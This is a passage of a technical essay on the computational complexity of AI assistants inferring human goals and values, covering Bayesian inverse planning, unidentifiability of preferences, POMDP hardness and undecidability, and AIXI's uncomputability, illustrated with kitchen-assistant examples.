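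$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{fruit})=\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-5}}\approx 0.88$$

If they want crisps, the two Q-values swap and the probability is 0.12. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior probability of 0.88 that they want fruit, and a second step right raises it to 0.98. With β = 0.1, the first step would have raised it only to 0.55.

Now suppose that the person needs a bowl for the fruit, and the bowls are in the pantry. Someone who wants fruit must walk nine steps, three left to the pantry and six back, or 11 if they start by going right. A step left therefore has a probability of 0.88 under both goals and leaves the posterior at ½. If the person didn't need a bowl, the same step would have made crisps much more likely. To interpret this single step, the assistant has to plan the whole trip for each goal.

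### One planning problem for every candidate

The Q-values satisfy an equation that relates each state to the states that can follow it:

$$Q(s,a;\theta)=R(s,a;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta)$$

A standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess for every Q-value and repeatedly applies this equation to all states and actions until the Q-values converge. Since the reward R depends on θ, the assistant generally has to repeat the computation for each θ. For a thousand candidate value systems, it must solve a thousand planning problems before the quick Bayesian update, and each problem can have exponentially many states.

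Baker and colleagues worked with much smaller problems. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares and rated which of three marked places it was heading for. The researchers compared these ratings with four models. One assumed a single fixed goal, one let the goal change along the way, and one allowed for a stop at an intermediate place. The fourth ignored planning and used only the direction of the latest step. The changing-goal model matched people's ratings best in this experiment and a second, where people judged earlier moments in hindsight. In a third experiment, people saw several walks and predicted another. The model with intermediate stops matched their predictions best, with a correlation of 0.97.

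The experimenters designed the paths, so these results are evidence about how people interpret behaviour. An assistant also needs to know how people actually behave. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may move around obstacles almost optimally, but acknowledge that human action may be irrational in many situations.

### Several goals at once

Inferring goals can be hard even when somebody else has already done the planning. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, by Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, showed that the three planning models in the maze study have treewidth of at most 6, however many actions the observer sees, so exact inference in them takes polynomial time. But the models allow little more than one goal at a time, and people often have several. Blokpoel's 2010 master's thesis, which has the same title, describes a boy whose stomach rumbles.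 He finds a sour apple in the kitchen, rejects it and eats a candy bar, and his mother concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet.

When a person may have any number of goals at once, finding the most probable combination from their actions is NP-hard. Blokpoel and colleagues proved this by reduction from 3-SAT. They turned each variable into a goal that the person either has or lacks, and each clause into an action that the person takes exactly when their goals satisfy that clause. An observer who has seen all the actions can find a combination of goals with positive probability only by solving the original 3-SAT problem. The input already includes the probability of every action given the goals, so this hardness is in addition to the computation needed for planning.

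*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel et al., 2013) examines five parameters of the input to identify which make goal inference difficult.

| Parameter | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| \|A\| | Number of observed actions | How long the assistant has watched |
| a | Possible values of each action | What the person could do next |
| \|G\| | Number of goal variables | Separate aims, such as the dish, the cost and the time it takes |
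| g | Possible values of each goal variable | How many dishes the person might want |
| 1 − p | How far the best explanation falls short of certainty | How ambiguous the behaviour is |

Zeppi and Blokpoel summarize which restrictions make inverse planning fixed-parameter tractable.

| Parameters kept small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| \|G\| and g | Yes |
| 1 − p and g | Yes |
| \|A\|, a and \|G\| | No |
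| \|A\|, a and g | No |
| 1 − p alone | Not known |

If there are few goal variables (small |G|) and each can take few values (small g), there are few combinations of goals to check. If 1 − p is small, one combination has most of the probability. Limiting only |G| does not help enough, because five goal variables with a thousand values each have 10¹⁵ combinations.

Watching fewer actions does not make the problem tractable either. Goals can depend on one another through their own Bayesian network, so a single action can encode a whole logical formula, as making the lentil stew did. Blokpoel and colleagues showed that the problem also stays hard when the record of actions is long.

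The earlier proofs list the number of goals, or 1 − p, as sufficient by itself, but they assume that every variable has a limited number of values, which amounts to limiting g.

Every known tractable case therefore requires a small g. Zeppi and Blokpoel looked for something in human culture that might keep g small. They started from the mindshaping hypothesis, the idea that imitation, teaching and social norms make people similar enough to understand. Habits might limit how many goals people pursue at once, and norms might make behaviour less ambiguous. But Zeppi and Blokpoel found no proposed mechanism that limits how many values each goal can take. A designer can impose such a limit for a kitchen assistant with a short menu, but less easily for someone's values as a whole.

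### Optimal people and bounded people

In the maze study, the walker could see everything. A person in a real kitchen might not know whether there are any eggs left, so they face a POMDP. Modelling them as an optimal planner means solving that POMDP, which is PSPACE-hard in general. The assistant would have to solve such a problem for every θ just to compute the probability of one action.

The resulting model would also be wrong about people. If no fast algorithm can find the optimal plan, the person presumably can't find it either, and the assistant would do an enormous computation to predict behaviour that no human produces. Boltzmann noise does not fix this, because the formula adds randomness only after computing perfect Q-values. The assumption of optimal planning is most plausible for easy problems, such as walking around a table, which also take little computation.

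The alternative is to model the person as a bounded planner, who thinks a few steps ahead, uses rules of thumb and sometimes forgets things. The assistant can simulate this kind of planning with little computation, but it has to infer how the person plans as well as what they want. With a thousand value systems and fifty kinds of planner, there are 50,000 combinations to consider. Blokpoel's thesis makes the related point that if people only approximate Bayesian inference, the approximation is the more accurate model of them, and researchers should spell it out and check whether it is tractable.

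### Simulating a person who plans a few steps ahead

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a method that infers a person's goals by modelling them as a planner with limited computation. The simulated person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and searches again when it ends or when something unexpected happens. In the main accuracy tests, the budget lets the person consider about 38 states on average. The person tends to explore states that seem promising, based on the path cost so far and a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

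The inference method, called sequential inverse plan search, maintains a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, and never computes a complete policy for any goal. When the assistant observes a new step, the method extends only the plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation. It then reweights each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the step. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it discards unlikely ones and copies likely ones.

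Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the Boltzmann likelihood and runs value iteration for each goal. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of the behaviour, and the average computing time per observed step.

| Task | Goals | States | Inverse plan search | Boltzmann with value iteration |
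|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.55 s | 92%, 0.16 s |
| Collecting a gem behind locked doors | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.15 s | 56%, 63.6 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

On the taxi task, which has only 125 states, solving the whole planning problem was faster and more accurate. On the gem and server tasks, the Boltzmann method did no better than guessing, because value iteration stopped after 250,000 updates without converging. Another version was given the observed behaviour in advance, so it could concentrate on the states that mattered. It identified the right goal every time on the server task, taking 6 seconds per step. The ordinary version therefore failed on that task mainly because of insufficient computation, rather than because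 of its model of the planner.

The test behaviour came from optimal planners and from the same bounded planner that the inference method assumed, which favoured the method. When five real people provided the behaviour, the method still ranked the right goal first 79% of the time on the gem task and 73% on the block task. When a simulated person used a cruder rule of thumb than the method assumed, accuracy on the block task fell from 87% to 43%, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the behaviour being more random.

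The difference between the two models of people is clearest when a plan fails. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people a player who wanted a red gem behind two doors. The player opened the first door without collecting the other keys, then got stuck at the second. Human observers recognized that the player wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. At the same point, the Boltzmann model lowered its probability for the red gem and favoured a yellow one, the only gem the player could still reach without a key. An assistant using this model would infer the wrong goal just when the player needed help.

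Alanqary and colleagues' model allows for poor plans and for slips in carrying them out. Its inferences correlated with human judgements at 0.87 across 16 sequences of behaviour in the gem puzzle. Simpler models did slightly better on the sequences where the player's only mistakes were slips. In the block task, the model also allows for players confusing the goal itself, for example by misspelling the word they are trying to build.

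These methods still choose from a short list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) handles longer lists by guessing possible goals from surface cues and then evaluating the guesses with Bayesian inference. In a game where people guess which word someone is spelling with blocks, this method came close to the accuracy of exact inference over hundreds of goals with a fraction of the computation. Misleading cues can cause the model to guess wrong, as they do with people. Sampling goals avoids the need for a small g, but if nothing in the person's behaviour suggests their real goal, the assistant may never consider it.

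### Planning well from false beliefs

People can also plan well but start from false beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users with faulty memories. The simulated user has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to whichever end of a corridor has the same object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability m. A user with m = 0 looks once and walks to the correct end. One with m = 0.7 sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to look again, and one with m = 1 picks an end at random without looking.

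The assistant sees what the user does, but doesn't know m or what the user currently remembers. Computing the exact posterior would mean summing over every possible sequence of damaged memories. Zhu and colleagues put the amount of computation at around |S|ᵗ · t! after t steps, where |S| is the number of states. Their approximate method tracks several candidate values of m, with a sample of possible memories for each, and the computation per update grows only in proportion to t. The method took 45 steps to eliminate 90% of the initial error in estimating m, and after 100 steps its average error was about 0.009.

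In a second experiment, the assistant chose what help to offer. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful users, and told the most forgetful users directly where to go.

The users were simulated, and the assistant knew in advance both the user's task and how memories fade. Zhu and colleagues also had to train a separate policy for each of 11 values of m before inference could begin. If the assistant also had to infer the user's values from a thousand possibilities, the same approach would require 11,000 policies. The simulated user still plans optimally given what they remember, so modelling their memory adds computation without removing the need to compute optimal plans.

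### What behaviour cannot settle

In the memory experiment, values of m such as 0.4 and 0.6 could both fit the early behaviour, but further observation distinguished them. Further observation can't always distinguish between explanations. Suppose the person in the corridor goes to the pantry every morning and eats crisps. They might prefer crisps and be good at getting what they want, or they might prefer fruit but give in to impulse.

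With the Boltzmann likelihood and β = 1, each three-step walk to the pantry multiplies the odds in favour of crisps by about 400. After ten mornings, the odds are about 10²⁶ to 1. This calculation is easy and correct, but it leaves out the possibility that the person prefers fruit and goes for crisps on impulse. If the designer adds that possibility, with a model of impulse that predicts exactly the same walks, no number of mornings can distinguish the two explanations.

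This problem is called unidentifiability. Unlike computational hardness, it would remain even with an infinitely fast computer.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even complete knowledge of a person's policy π rules out no reward function without assumptions about the person's planner. They define a planner as any function p that takes a reward function R and produces a policy. A pair (p, R) explains π if p(R) = π. Every R belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π. Using an earlier theorem, they add that whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the worst regret possible.

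Preferring simpler explanations, an obvious response, would not rule out every absurd one. The researchers point out three absurd explanations that are simple as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but their argument doesn't depend on computing it.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
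| Follows π regardless of reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Any explanation of the policy π must contain enough information to produce it. The three in the table contain little else, so they are close to the simplest possible. In another explanation, the person wants the opposite of everything they really want and plans as badly as possible to get it. This differs from the correct explanation only by two reversed signs. If reversing them makes the program 10 bits longer, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the correct explanation about a thousand times more probable, and observing more behaviour cannot increase that factor.

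These results depend on the programming language, because an artificial language could make any chosen explanation short. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They also argue that the correct explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what somebody will pay for wine or chocolate. They do not prove this claim, and the argument about the mirror image does not depend on it, but they support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

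Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar point with his "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what they would do after any possible sequence of observations. Christiano considers it wide open. Better prediction does not solve it, since a perfect model of someone's behaviour only allows a machine to imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which of their actions were mistakes. Asking them doesn't automatically help, because the table already includes their answers to every question, and the machine still has to decide which to trust.

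Mindermann and Armstrong see "no reason for despair". People regularly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Designers could build such assumptions into a machine. The Boltzmann likelihood already contains one, because a positive β means that people tend to choose what is better for them. This excludes the mirror image, in which people have the opposite values and tend to choose what is worse for them. A less rigid approach would start from this assumption and let the model learn systematic departures from it. The posterior would then depend partly on the designers' view of what counts as a mistake, which cannot be checked by collecting more data.

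Christiano accepts that simple models of error can work in narrow domains where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. One reader of his post suggested that when a preference is unclear, a machine should protect the person's ability to choose for themselves, even if this predictably satisfies their preferences less well. This would limit the damage from a wrong guess, but the machine would still need a way to detect when its model of the person is unreliable.

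Evidence from inside the brain might also help, because the theorem considers only behaviour, and two planners can produce the same behaviour through different processes. Christiano thinks that progress in cognitive science might provide an answer, but that it is much more likely to show that the question was poorly defined. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimizes, he expects it to be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone trying to help a person wants to know.

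## Choosing the best plan under uncertainty

An assistant with an exact posterior still has to find the best policy. When part of the world is hidden, the number of policies to compare grows extremely fast.

### Plans that branch

Suppose an assistant has two possible actions, and after each one the person either nods or frowns. A complete plan is a policy tree. It starts with a first action, then splits into one action for after a nod and another for after a frown, and continues to split at every step. Over five steps, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 points at which the plan must name one of the two actions, so there are 2³¹ plans, or about 2.1 billion. A sixth step raises the number to 2⁶³, about 9 × 10¹⁸. With |A| actions, |O| possible observations and T steps, the number of plans is

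$$|A|^{\,(|O|^{T}-1)/(|O|-1)}$$

The exponent itself grows exponentially with T.

In an MDP, the agent sees the full state, so it can ignore how it got there. It finds the best action in every state for the last step, uses those results to find the best actions for the step before, and continues back to the first step. With 1,000 states, two actions and five steps, this takes at most 10 million multiplications. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) notes that polynomial-time methods exist for a fixed number of steps, for an unlimited future with discounting, and for long-run average cost. It also proves that all three problems are among the hardest in P, which suggests that using many processors in parallel would not speed them up much.

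These methods need a list of all the states, which can be exponentially longer than a compact description of the same kitchen. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) proves that for compactly described MDPs, even coming within a fixed amount of the best expected reward is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this hardness result does not depend on assuming P ≠ NP. However, the proof uses rewards too large to write out in full, which real designers would avoid.

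When the state is hidden, the agent can still reason backwards, but it must do so over belief states, and there are infinitely many of them. The expected reward of any single plan, however, is linear in the belief. In the kitchen example, suppose the assistant has ruled out soup, and let p be the probability that the person wants an omelette. With the rewards given earlier, heating the pan has an expected reward of 3 + 2p, fetching the flour 8 − 9p, and asking 7 − 3p. Fetching the flour is best when p is below 1/6, heating the pan is best when p is above 4/5, and asking is best in between, so three plans are enough to cover every possible value of p.

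Exact POMDP algorithms build longer plans out of shorter ones and discard every plan that is not the best for at least one belief. However, the number of remaining plans can still grow exponentially with the number of steps, and Lusena and colleagues report that all known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

### How hard the exact problem is

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The problem is to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected reward within a number of steps no larger than the size of the input.

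The problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm doesn't have to store the whole tree. It can follow one sequence of actions and observations to the end, record the result, and reuse the same memory for the next sequence. This takes little memory but exponential time, since two actions and two observations per step give 4ᵀ sequences over T steps. The proof of hardness encodes logical formulas with alternating "for all" and "there exists" as planning problems.

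Planning remains PSPACE-complete in situations close to the one the ideal agent faces. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2007 proof that this holds even when no action can change the hidden state. An assistant that only asks questions is in this position, because it learns about the person's values without changing them. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proves the same result for assistants that are uncertain only about the person's goal.

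The best plan may be too long to write down, so designers might consider only plans with a short description, such as a page of rules. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (Mundhenk, 2000) shows that finding the best such plan is NP^PP-complete, as is the MAP problem of finding a person's most probable values after averaging over their moods. NP^PP is contained in PSPACE, so restricting the plan's length probably makes the problem somewhat easier, but it remains intractable.

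### Settling for a nearly optimal plan

A plan that earned 90% of the best possible reward would be good enough for most purposes. Lusena and colleagues proved that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the best achievable reward to within 90%, or any other fixed fraction. The theorem is about estimating the reward rather than finding a plan because a polynomial-time algorithm would not have time to write out a full plan.

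A simpler proof in the same paper, for agents that observe nothing, shows how a small difference in reward can become a large one. In a kitchen version of the proof, a robot cook with no sensors serves one guest every evening, picked at random from the same m people, and never learns who came. As in the cooking version of 3-SAT, each guest has three wishes about the ingredients and is satisfied if the dish meets at least one.

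If some dish satisfies everyone in a group of m people, the robot can succeed every evening. Otherwise, it fails each evening with a probability of at least 1/m. For ten people, the best success rate is therefore either 1 or at most 0.9, and a rough estimate could miss the difference. But if the robot gets a reward only for succeeding on 100 evenings in a row, its best chance of the reward is still 1 when such a dish exists, and at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, when none does. Even a very crude estimate can distinguish these cases, so computing such an estimate is enough to solve 3-SAT. For m people, m² evenings reduce the second probability to at most e⁻ᵐ.

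The result of that argument depends on P ≠ NP. For plans that respond to observations, Lusena and colleagues proved the stronger result about PSPACE by combining a similar repetition with games that a player can win either almost always or almost never.

Simplifying the agent does not make good guarantees possible either. A stationary policy depends only on the latest observation. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a stationary policy that does at least as well as the average stationary policy.

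Absolute error is no easier to guarantee in general, because rewards have no natural scale. Multiplying every reward by a million leaves the best plan unchanged but makes an error of one unit a million times less important. An algorithm that always came within one unit of the best value could therefore also guarantee a small relative error. This argument fails if the rewards have a fixed upper limit. Lusena and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko for agents that try to reach a goal, where a plan's value is its probability of success and cannot exceed 1. If only a few hidden states can produce any given observation, an efficient algorithm can get within a fixed error of the best probability.

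Lusena and colleagues also stress that many individual problems have fast algorithms that find nearly optimal plans. Hsu, Lee and Rong, in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, identified one reason, which is that similar beliefs have similar values, so an algorithm can plan for a sample of beliefs and use the results for others nearby. The computing time is polynomial in the covering number, the number of small regions needed to cover all the beliefs the agent could reach.

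Counting the beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 0.1 gives a rough idea of how the covering number grows. There are 66 of these for three dishes, 92,378 for ten and about 4 × 10¹³ for a hundred. As the number of dishes increases, an assistant that can reach every possible belief soon has too many to cover. However, a truthful answer about the dish makes the assistant certain, so an assistant that asks early may reach only a few beliefs. The covering number therefore depends on how informative the person's behaviour is, as well as on the number of candidate values.

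### Planning without an end date

A household assistant usually works with no fixed end date, and some questions about planning with no limit on the number of steps are undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no algorithm can always determine whether a POMDP with no such limit has a policy that exceeds a given level of performance. This answered a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open in 1987.

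The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a sequence of letters. After each letter, it moves to a state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter and its current state. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any sequence leaves the automaton in an accepting state with a probability above some threshold, such as ½.

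This is a planning problem for an agent that observes nothing. Each letter is an action, the automaton's state is the hidden state of the world, and a final action stops the process, yielding a reward if the state is accepting. A plan is then a sequence of letters.

The emptiness problem is undecidable because a sequence of letters can contain the complete record of a computation. An automaton has too little memory to run an arbitrary program, but it may be able to check a record of the program running. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton's 1989 proof used a simple computer that stores all its data in two counters. If the record writes each number as a row of letters, checking it mainly involves comparing the lengths of two rows.

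A machine with a fixed memory cannot count arbitrarily long rows. In *the unbounded power of randomness* (2009), Lipton describes a method by Rūsiņš Freivalds that compares them by flipping coins. To compare a row of a's with a row of b's:

1. The machine checks that both lengths leave the same remainder when divided by 1,000. This needs only a small memory. If the lengths pass the check but still differ, they differ by at least 1,000.
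2. It flips a coin for every letter. If all the coins for one row come up heads and those for the other do not, the first row wins the round.
3. It plays more rounds until one row has won 100 times. If the other row has not won at all, the machine rejects the record.

When the rows are equally long, both have the same chance of winning, so a result of 100 to 0 has a probability of 2⁻⁹⁹. When one row is at least 1,000 letters longer than the other, the shorter row is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to win a round, so the machine almost certainly rejects the record. The machine only has to store two small scores.

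The plan repeats the same record many times to provide enough rounds. A plan that succeeds with high probability then exists if and only if the computation halts, so an algorithm that could determine whether such a plan exists would solve the halting problem.

Planning can be undecidable even in a small world. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote constructed a seven-state automaton for which the problem is undecidable even though only the starting probabilities vary. In planning terms, a designer who knew exactly how this world works would still have no general method for determining, from the agent's initial belief, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above 1/7.

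In these proofs, the hidden state changes as the agent acts. A kitchen assistant would face such a state if it could not observe the oven's temperature or the person's mood. The proofs do not directly apply when the only thing hidden from the assistant is a fixed θ.

Madani and colleagues proved that the problem is undecidable under four measures of performance over an unlimited future: total reward with discounting, total reward without discounting, average reward per step, and the probability of avoiding certain states. They extended the result to approximation only for the measures without discounting. As Lusena and colleagues describe the automaton proof, its construction can ensure that the best plan's value is either at least 1 − δ or at most δ, with δ as small as desired. Approximation fails for these measures because even a rough estimate of that value would be enough to determine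 whether the computation stops.

### How discounting helps

With discounting, rewards in the distant future eventually become too small to matter. If every reward is between 0 and 1, everything after the first T steps can add at most

$$\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}=\frac{\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, the total reward is at most 100. The steps after the first T can contribute at most 100 × 0.99ᵀ, which first falls below 0.01 at T = 917. The agent can therefore find the best plan for 917 steps, follow it, and do anything afterwards, losing no more than 0.01. There are finitely many plans of that length, so a computer could in principle find the best one by trying them all.

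In practice, this search is impossible. With two possible observations per step, a single plan must specify an action at 2⁹¹⁷ − 1 points, or about 10²⁷⁶. Allowing a larger error hardly helps, because doubling the allowed error shortens the plan by only about 69 steps.

A lower γ shortens the plan much more. With γ = 0.9 and the same tolerance, 66 steps are enough. But lowering γ also makes the assistant care less about later rewards. If each step lasts a second, even an assistant with γ = 0.99 gives a reward 15 minutes from now about a ten-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. It would have almost no reason to avoid giving someone food poisoning that starts the next morning. To give a reward one day away half the weight of an immediate one, the assistant would have to plan about two million steps ahead.

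With discounting, an algorithm can compute a nearly optimal plan, but Madani and colleagues showed that comparing the best achievable reward exactly with a threshold is still undecidable. By looking further ahead, an algorithm can find increasingly narrow upper and lower limits on that reward. If the true value is above or below the threshold, the limits eventually show which. If it equals the threshold, the limits never settle the question, and no algorithm can recognize every such case. An assistant would rarely need to know whether a plan is worth exactly 50 units or a tiny fraction more, so in practice the size of the search is a much more serious obstacle than undecidability.

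### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Another approach is to learn by trial and error instead of planning for every possible observation. Posterior sampling is a simple way to do this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were certainly true. It then updates the posterior and draws again. For each draw, the agent has to solve only an ordinary MDP.

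For example, suppose the same guest comes to dinner every evening, and the assistant knows only that it is one of ten people. Each of the ten again has three wishes and is satisfied if the dish grants at least one. Each evening, the assistant draws a person from its posterior and cooks something that would satisfy them. If the real guest is unhappy, the assistant can rule out the person it drew. It therefore serves at most nine bad dinners, which make little difference over a thousand evenings.

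Posterior sampling comes close to Bayes-optimal performance in the long run if no mistake is permanent. It runs in polynomial time if the hypotheses are a list of MDPs with all their states written out.

A trap is a situation that permanently reduces the reward the agent can obtain. Suppose the guest never returns after a bad dinner but returns every evening after a good one. The assistant gets only one attempt, so it needs to find the dish that would satisfy the largest number of possible guests. Seeing the guest's reactions during the cooking would not help, because the guest is already satisfied once the assistant has granted one wish.

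If there are m equally likely guests and some dish satisfies them all, the assistant can be certain of success. If there is no such dish, the assistant's probability of success is at most 1 − 1/m. It is therefore NP-hard to find a plan whose probability of success is guaranteed to be less than 1/m below the best. In this example, nothing happens at random after the guest is chosen, the list of hypotheses is short, and the assistant can compute the exact posterior almost instantly, so the only difficult part is choosing the plan.

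A theorem by Johan Håstad implies a stronger result: even when some dish would satisfy every possible guest, finding one that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of them is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a loss much smaller than 1/8, however many guests there are.

Posterior sampling can also cause avoidable disasters. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that someone has a severe nut allergy, but nuts would improve their breakfast if they had no allergy. Each time the assistant draws a hypothesis, it has a 1% chance of drawing "no allergy" and serving nuts. If it learns nothing more, the probability that it has served nuts at least once is 63% after 100 draws and over 99% after 500. A Bayes-optimal assistant would leave out the nuts or ask.

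An assistant that uses posterior sampling never asks, because it always acts as if it knew the answer. In the original kitchen example with three dishes, it would heat the pan with probability 0.64, fetch the flour with probability 0.32 and boil water with probability 0.04. Its expected reward would be about 3.2, compared with 5 for asking first. If the assistant faces this choice repeatedly, the loss matters less as it learns, but this doesn't help when the first mistake is permanent.

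Regret guarantees usually assume that the environment has no traps, meaning mistakes the agent cannot recover from. An assistant to real people cannot assume this, since it might injure someone, reveal a secret or delete the only copy of a file. To plan well around such risks, it has to compare a plan's consequences under many hypotheses at once, and this comparison makes planning hard.

### Agents that consider every computable world

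So far, the agent has known how the world works apart from some hidden state. AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts with almost no such knowledge. Its hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives simpler environments a higher prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

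Leike and Hutter proved that no version of AIXI is computable. They assume that some program computes AIXI's actions, then construct an environment that runs this program and compares its output with the agent's actions. The environment gives no reward until the agent's action differs from the program's output, then gives the maximum reward at every later step.

Because this environment is computable, AIXI gives it some positive prior probability w. By definition, AIXI always acts as its own program predicts, so it never receives a reward. As it learns to predict the consequences of its behaviour, its expected future reward falls towards zero. But all the evidence is consistent with this environment, which rewards deviation, so the expected value of deviating never falls below w. Eventually, deviating is better than what AIXI does, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI acts optimally.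 In the kitchen example, this environment corresponds to a person who can predict the assistant perfectly and enjoys only what they did not predict.

Some uncomputable problems are limit computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has done so. For the halting problem, the program can start by guessing "never stops" and change its guess if the computation stops. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be useful to practical research.

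AIXI fails this test under its original definition for two reasons. When two actions have exactly the same value, a limit-computable procedure cannot always detect the tie. The original definition also counts only rewards in futures that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, and another gives a tiny reward but lets the world continue forever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second. Leike and Hutter revised the definition to count all rewards and allowed the agent to fall short of the optimum by a small amount ε. The table shows their results for an agent that discounts rewards over an unlimited future.

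| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that it is in a particular computable world | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, original definition | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| AIXI, revised definition | Not computable | Limit computable, but not computable |

The negative results for the original definition, and for coming within ε under the revised one, apply to particular choices of the programming language that AIXI uses to measure simplicity. Both AIXI and the agent in the first row can ignore the distant future, just as the assistant with γ = 0.99 could stop after 917 steps. But AIXI's beliefs about even the next few steps depend on what infinitely many programs would do, including some that never produce an answer. For some programming languages, nearly optimal behaviour is uncomputable even with a finite lifetime.

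Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, also describes a limit-computable agent that explores more than AIXI. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that, on average over time, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable. This guarantee is weak in a world with traps. An agent that has destroyed everything of value still meets it, because it can no longer achieve anything better.

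The same limits apply to Dewey's value learner, since AIXI is a special case of it. Suppose Dewey's agent makes the same predictions about the world as AIXI and has only one utility function in its pool, which adds up the rewards it has received. It then chooses the same actions as AIXI, so no algorithm can compute what it does. This agent has no uncertainty about values, so telling it exactly what people want would not make it computable. It is uncomputable because it considers every computable world.

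To allow every computable utility function, the designers would also need to know which programs always produce a score. No algorithm can determine this for every program.

Designers can avoid both problems by giving the agent a finite list of computable worlds and utility functions and a computable rule for weighing the evidence. Nearly optimal planning is then computable again, although the search is still exponential. The list can omit the environment from Leike and Hutter's proof, which has to run the agent's own program. However, a list that omits everything that predicts the agent in this way also omits people who understand their assistant well enough to anticipate what it will do.

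## Helping a person whose goal is hidden

In a general POMDP, any part of the world can be hidden and can change while it is hidden. Often, the only thing hidden from an assistant is the person's goal, which stays the same from start to finish. The assistant can see the kitchen and everything the person does in it. Fern and colleagues modeled this situation as a hidden-goal MDP to find out whether helping somebody is easier than planning in general.

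A hidden-goal MDP contains a list of states, a list of possible goals with their probabilities, and the actions available to the person and the assistant, with their effects and rewards. It also contains the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal. The person first draws a goal at random, then takes turns with the assistant, which may choose to do nothing. The person's policy can be poor, but it depends only on the goal and the current state, so the person never adapts to the assistant's plans. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that finding the best response to a fixed human policy in an assistance game is also a single-agent POMDP.

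These assumptions remove the earlier obstacles to inference. The possible goals are listed, so the assistant can update its posterior in one pass over them. The person's policy is part of the input, so the assistant can look up each likelihood instead of solving a planning problem. With ten possible dishes, the assistant is in one of ten ordinary MDPs with the same states, but it doesn't know which.

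Planning in a hidden-goal MDP is still PSPACE-complete, as it is for POMDPs in general, even if every action has a predictable effect. This is surprising, because Fern and colleagues cite a proof that POMDPs with predictable effects are only NP-complete. In a hidden-goal MDP, however, the person's choices can be random even when the effects of actions are not.

### Goals as clauses

The proof starts from quantified formulas, such as

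$$\forall x\,\exists y\;\,(x\lor y)\land(\lnot x\lor\lnot y)$$

which reads "for all x there is a y such that x or y is true, and x or y is false". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. Fern and colleagues turn the formula into a person who needs help:

1. Each clause becomes a possible goal, and the person picks one of them at random.
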